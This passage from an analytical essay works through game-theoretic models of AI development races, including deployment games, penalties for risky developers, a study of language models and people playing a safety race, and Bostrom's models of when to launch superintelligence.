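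The two kinds of model can also describe the same game. Tan compares leading with following, but a player who holds back may also find that its rival holds back too, in which case nobody deploys. Give that result a payoff of 0. If both players try to deploy, suppose each has an even chance of leading. When V is 100 and D is 200, the payoffs are:

- Both hold back: 0.
- Deploy while the rival holds back: −30.
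- Both try to deploy: −55, halfway between −30 and −80.
- Hold back while the rival deploys: −80.

This game is a stag hunt, as is every game in the suicide region, because a player there loses by deploying alone but loses more by following. Tan's finding that the region grows with D is therefore equivalent to the finding that a large loss from disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. When V is 100, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once D passes 125.

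A higher D also makes the mutual pause easier to reach. At a D of 200, a player should hold back if it is at least 45% sure that its rival will do the same. At 2,000, it needs to be only about 3% sure.

Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, although in a stag hunt trust is enough for a pause to hold. He also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that makes people take the danger more seriously, will not stop the race by itself. He is right about players who are certain that their rivals will deploy. For others, a warning shot that raises both sides' estimates of D could make a pause possible.

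Tan's own discussion of inspections supports this. If inspections show that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, a player can take the time to make its AI safe without fear of coming second. But a player that learns from an inspection that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe AI to avoid defeat.

### Making the risk-taker pay

The shared loss also means that each player ignores the harm it does to the other. When D is 200, a leader who considers only its own payoff would deploy once V reaches 150. A planner who adds up both players' payoffs would count the loss twice and wait until V reaches 283. In the race, the players deploy once V reaches 17.

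Tan suggests a penalty that does not cancel because it appears only in the leader's payoff. If the leader pays it when its AI is misaligned, a penalty of 2D, or 400 in the example, raises the threshold for deploying to the planner's 283. Since nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, the leader would have to hand over the money beforehand and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

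Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. However, in his formula the leader pays the penalty only if the AI is misaligned, while in his description the leader forfeits the money for any uncertified deployment, whether or not anything goes wrong. A penalty that is charged either way can be smaller and have the same effect. In the example, 160 would be enough instead of 400. Sharing the prize could also reach the planner's threshold, but the follower would need about 47% of it.

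### When only careless developers lose

In a family of models by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, the developer that takes the risk bears the whole loss. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with two strategies, always safe and always unsafe. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones. If they take no precautions at all, a disaster destroys everything they have earned with probability p. A safe developer that loses the race keeps its income from products sold along the way.

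In these evolutionary models, developers copy strategies that earn more rather than calculating an equilibrium. The modeller looks at which strategy spreads.

In a short race the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, which can be left out. Set the average payoff for two safe developers at 1 each. An unsafe developer gets 2s(1 − p) against a safe one, which gets 0, and two unsafe developers get s(1 − p) each. With s = 1.5:

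| Chance of disaster, p | Game | Better for the two developers together | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | deadlock | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | prisoner's dilemma | safe | unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | stag hunt | safe | unsafe |
| Above 78% | stag hunt | safe | safe |

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators need to promote safety only when the risk is in the middle range, from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). At lower risks, they count unsafe development as the better collective outcome.

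That judgement depends on who bears the loss. In this model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developers' winnings and harms no one else, so a 30% chance of disaster can be worth accepting for speed. Suppose a disaster also did 20 units of damage to the public. Two unsafe developers would then be better overall only if p, the chance of disaster, were below 1/23, or about 4%.

Cimpeanu and colleagues find that in a long race, where the prize is remote and income along the way matters most, developers can instead be too cautious when the risk is low. Regulators may then need to encourage them to move faster. This advice also relies on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developers that cause it.

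When every developer has about the same number of competitors, the results stay close to those in the table. When a few developers have many competitors and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry by focusing on a few companies.

### People and language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares language models with people in a race that also puts only the risk-taker's payoff in danger. This is the game used earlier to show how one race can be any of four games.

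In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe step, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe step, which advances them by 1.5 and pays more. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, but may lose everything, including earlier income. The chance of this loss is the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The player who is behind keeps its income no matter how many unsafe steps it took.

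Pham and colleagues' evolutionary model predicts that players will switch to safe play only at the highest of these three risks. Unsafe steps make up 99.2% and 98.0% of the total at the first two levels, and 1.9% at the highest.

They tested seven language models, with 60 records of play from each, and compared these records with those of 340 people from an experiment by Domingos and Han. The table shows the average share of unsafe steps in the first five rounds.

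| Players | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it played differently. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

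A rival's previous move best predicted what people did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and safe in almost every high-risk one, which is close to the theoretical recommendation. How people played had almost no connection with their attitude to risk, which Domingos and Han measured before the race with a choice of gambles. By contrast, telling a language model to act as a more risk-loving executive raised its share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points.

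It is not clear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. This model was not one of the seven, so the test is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the others made the same mistakes. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they used.

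The game also leaves out harm to anyone but the winner. Suppose a disaster wiped out both players' payoffs. Against an unsafe rival, a player who is always safe would then get 5.4 × (1 − p) instead of 5.4, while an unsafe player would still get 68 × (1 − p), so being unsafe would always be the better reply. In the original game, where only the winner bears the loss, being safe is the better reply to an unsafe rival once p passes 92%. The best reply to a safe rival is the same in both versions, because a safe rival can't cause a disaster.

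### When the loser's AI can also cause disaster

In most of these models, a careless loser does no damage, but a real one might cause a disaster during a failed test or deploy its AI shortly after the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show that this creates moral hazard, in which a party takes more risk when others bear part of the loss. As described earlier, the more enmity a state feels, the less it cares about precautions that would protect its rival's victory.

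The cancellation in Tan's model also fails if a second AI is dangerous. The payoffs are again a prize of 100, an investment cost of 10 and a loss of 200 for each player if there is a disaster. Suppose both players can deploy, and each AI has an independent 40% chance of causing disaster. The risk of disaster is then 40% if one player deploys and 64% if both do. If both deploy, each pays 10 and has an even chance of the prize.

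If the rival deploys, staying out is still worth −80, while joining in is worth 0.36 × 50 − 0.64 × 200 − 10 = −120. If the rival stays out, deploying alone is still worth −30, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. The player therefore does better by staying out whatever its rival does, which changes the game from a stag hunt to a harmony game.

When the loss from disaster is smaller, between about 33 and 125, each player wants to deploy if the other holds back and to hold back if the other deploys. This is a game of chicken, so each side has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

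Strong enmity can still make a player join a race even when it knows that joining will make the race more dangerous. Suppose the player values living under the rival's aligned AI at −150, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.83. Staying out is now worth 0.6 × (−150) − 80 = −170, and joining is worth −147, so the player joins. It counts the extra 24 percentage points of risk as a loss of 48 to itself but ignores the equal loss to its rival.

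For the same reason, a party should care about the safety of its rival's AI even if it expects to win. Helping the rival cut its AI's risk of disaster from 40% to 20% would lower the total risk with both AIs deployed from 64% to 52%. That would reduce each side's expected loss from disaster by 24, even if the help didn't slow the rival down.

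## The value of a world in which nobody builds

In Grace's three games and in Papenhausen's formula, each side gets 0 if nobody builds the AI. Any outcome can serve as the zero, but this choice makes it easy to overlook the assumption about how good or bad the world would be without the AI, which determines when building it is better than not building it.

### From the ratio to the baseline

Suppose instead that utopia is worth 1, doom is worth 0, and the world in which nobody builds is worth B, the baseline. A party that builds alone reaches utopia with probability 1 − p and doom with probability p, so its expected utility is 1 − p. Building alone pays if

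**p < 1 − B.**

On this scale, winning is 1 − B better than the baseline and doom is B worse, so doom is B/(1 − B) times as bad as winning is good. A ratio of nine therefore means that the world without the AI is worth 90% of the best outcome. Papenhausen called this ratio conservative, but someone who thinks that most of the future's value depends on AI would disagree.

| Baseline, B | How bad doom is compared with how good winning is | Building alone pays if the risk of doom is below | Value of the rival's victory if losing is as bad as winning is good |
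|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 times | 10% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | equal | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1/19 | 95% | −0.9 |

The last column applies another of Papenhausen's assumptions, that the loser loses as much as the winner gains, which puts the value of the rival's aligned victory at 2B − 1. At a baseline of 0.9, the rival's victory is nearly as good as the world without AI. At 0.5 it is as bad as doom, and at 0.05 it is far worse. Anyone who combines a low baseline with symmetrical payoffs is therefore assuming that the rival's victory would be very bad, even with aligned AI.

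If the rival's victory is still worth 0.8, changing only the baseline, B, can change the type of game. At a 20% risk of doom, building alone is worth 0.8, an even race is worth 0.72, and holding back while the rival builds is worth 0.64. A mutual pause is worth B. The game is a stag hunt if B is above 0.8 and a prisoner's dilemma if B is between 0.72 and 0.8. Below 0.72, both sides prefer a race to a pause. If B is 0.5, each side would even rather have the rival build the AI alone than have nobody build it.

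The rule also assumes that an aligned victory always leads to utopia. If an aligned victory is worth only A on average, building alone is worthwhile when p is below 1 − B/A. With B at 0.4, the threshold is 60% if A is 1 but only 20% if A is 0.5. Someone who expects a mediocre lock-in after an aligned victory should accept much less risk, unless they expect the world without AI to be equally disappointing.

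### What makes the baseline high or low

The baseline is high for someone who expects medicine, wealth and knowledge to keep improving without superintelligence and would be content with the result, and low for someone who expects stagnation. If humanity could never leave Earth without AI, the baseline could be close to zero on moral views that value the future in proportion to the resources people use well.

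Other existential risks also lower the value of a world without AI. Suppose such a world would be worth 0.9 if it lasted, but has a 30% chance of ending in some other catastrophe worth 0. Its expected value falls to 0.63, and the acceptable risk from AI rises from 10% to 37%. This assumes that an aligned AI would remove the other dangers completely. If it only halved them, an aligned victory would be worth 0.85 instead of 1, and the acceptable risk would be about 26%.

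These estimates assume that nobody ever builds AI. A pause followed by a safer attempt can be worth far more.

### A pause as a later draw

A temporary pause is like giving up a draw from one urn in order to draw later from a better one. Suppose building now carries a 20% risk of doom. After a ten-year pause the risk would be 10%, but in each year of the pause there is a 0.2% chance that some other disaster ends civilisation. Ignoring any other cost of delay, the pause is worth

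**0.998¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.88,**

compared with 0.8 for building now. The baseline is therefore 0.88 even for someone who thinks a world permanently without AI is worth only 0.05. The pause would remain better until the other risks reached about 1.2% a year.

Pausing can be better even if building AI later is only slightly safer than building it now. With other risks at 0.2% a year, pausing is better as long as the later risk of doom is below about 18.4%, compared with 20% now. But the later risk could also be higher than 20%, because if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards and leave less time to correct mistakes.

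A temporary pause might also become permanent. If the chance of that is 30% and a permanent ban is worth 0.05, the pause is worth only 0.63. The pause is better than not pausing only if that chance is below about 10%, or below about 21% for someone who values a permanent ban at 0.5. So two people can agree about the dangers of AI and the benefits of ten more years of research, but disagree about a pause because one of them thinks a permanent ban would be worse.

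### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400 comes from keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when p, the risk of doom, is below 97%. This is the rule p < 1 − B again, with a baseline B of 40/1,400, or about 0.03. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the baseline would be 0.67 and the threshold 33%.

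In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It compares launching now only with never launching, while his later models allow a delay.

In those models, people wait for safety research to reduce the risk, but some of them die before the launch. People have an average of 40 years left, so their yearly chance of dying is 2.5%. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of doom falls faster than people lose their chance of benefiting from a successful launch. For example, if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting initially lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while deaths lower people's chance of benefiting by about 1.9 points. These rates are close, so the best delay is only about eight months.

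Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which the risk of doom declines. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).**

The last column of the table gives this level.

| Yearly reduction in the risk of doom | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Waiting stops paying at a risk of |
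|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

The longest delays occur when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and futile if it is very slow. In the model, launching can be optimal even at a risk that most people would find appalling. If safety improves by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is optimal at a 50% risk of doom.

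Other assumptions about value can move the best launch date earlier or later. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant years of a very long life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 1.1 years.

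### Reach capability quickly, then pause

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, before progress slows again. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. At either level of risk, a decision-maker who could also speed up development would do best to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

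This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes. If safety research went no faster after AGI arrived, there would be no special reason to hurry towards it. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also favour longer delays. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 to 18 years when death rates have already fallen to the level expected after a successful launch.

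The models also have only one decision-maker. In a race, a developer can pause safely for nine months only if it is at least nine months ahead or its rivals pause too. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are currently a few months apart. He finds it relatively attractive for the leader to use up its lead working on safety, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

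He also warns that a pause could drive work into military or secret projects, or come so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. He does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

### The same risks with different people counted

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). According to his summary in the 2026 paper, when future generations are counted, even very long delays in technological development can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

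If a good future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of it. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing that whole future is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. On this view, the deaths of people now alive are still bad, but they are a tiny part of the total value at stake.

The main downside of delay is then the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation before the launch. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background danger against the danger from AI and concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

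The next table applies the same stopping rule to different people. The risk of doom falls by 10% a year in every row. For all future people, the yearly loss from waiting is only a 0.2% chance of another existential catastrophe.

| Whose interests count | Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Waiting stops paying at a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
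| A leader with 8 years left to live | 12.5% | none | none | 54% |
| The average person alive, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| A young adult with 60 years left | 1.7% | 4 years | 12.7 years | 13% |
| All future people | 0.2% | 22.5 years | 31.2 years | 1.9% |

All four agree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. They disagree about when to launch only because they lose different amounts by waiting. If other disasters had a 2.5% chance of wiping out civilisation each year, someone who counted all future people would launch at nearly the same time as the average person alive today.

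However, a long pause can be justified even without concern for future generations. If the starting risk is 50%, the average person alive today should want to wait more than nine years.

A state may not value any of these things. In the treaty model described earlier, a value of 1.5 for winning implies a baseline of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The model's other values for winning range from about 1 to 10, which implies baselines from nearly 1 down to 0.1. None of these figures measures how long a state's citizens would live.

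### Objections to each choice

Counting only people now alive leaves out much of what those people want. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that parents want their children to have happy lives, and that people want the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. He doesn't endorse considering only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views.

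Even a small concern for future generations can change the result. Another reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of doom at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

The same reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same expected value as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress, and that the lottery would produce very unequal lives. That is a reason to treat the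 two cases differently, but the model still leaves out the value of the descendants.

Readers also questioned the 1,400-year figure, objecting that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves and that a powerful ruler could force people into lives worse than death. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and the rest still had 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years. The threshold in the simplest model would then fall from 97% to 77%, and a terrible lock-in could lower it much further.

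Counting all future people creates the opposite problem, because there could be so many of them that the interests of everyone alive hardly affect the decision. Anyone who holds this view would have to accept tens of millions of deaths for each year of delay in exchange for a tiny reduction in a risk that nobody can measure precisely. A critic in the same discussion also doubted that most people hold this view, citing research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

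Valuing outcomes by a state's interests matches how governments often behave. Bostrom observed in that discussion that governments care relatively little about people in other countries or in the distant future. A reader replied that they plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste. But even if a model described a government's priorities accurately, that would not justify them, because an AI disaster would also kill people in countries that had no say in the race.

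The objection is even stronger if the utility function belongs to one leader. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a leader will build only if the risk of doom is below 50%, and the risk is now 60%. A new technique that cuts the risk to 40% makes the AI safer, but the leader will then build it.

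The comparison with surgery doesn't justify the leader's choice either, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. In the last table, a leader with eight years left would launch immediately at a 50% risk of killing everyone, including young adults who would prefer to wait almost 13 years.
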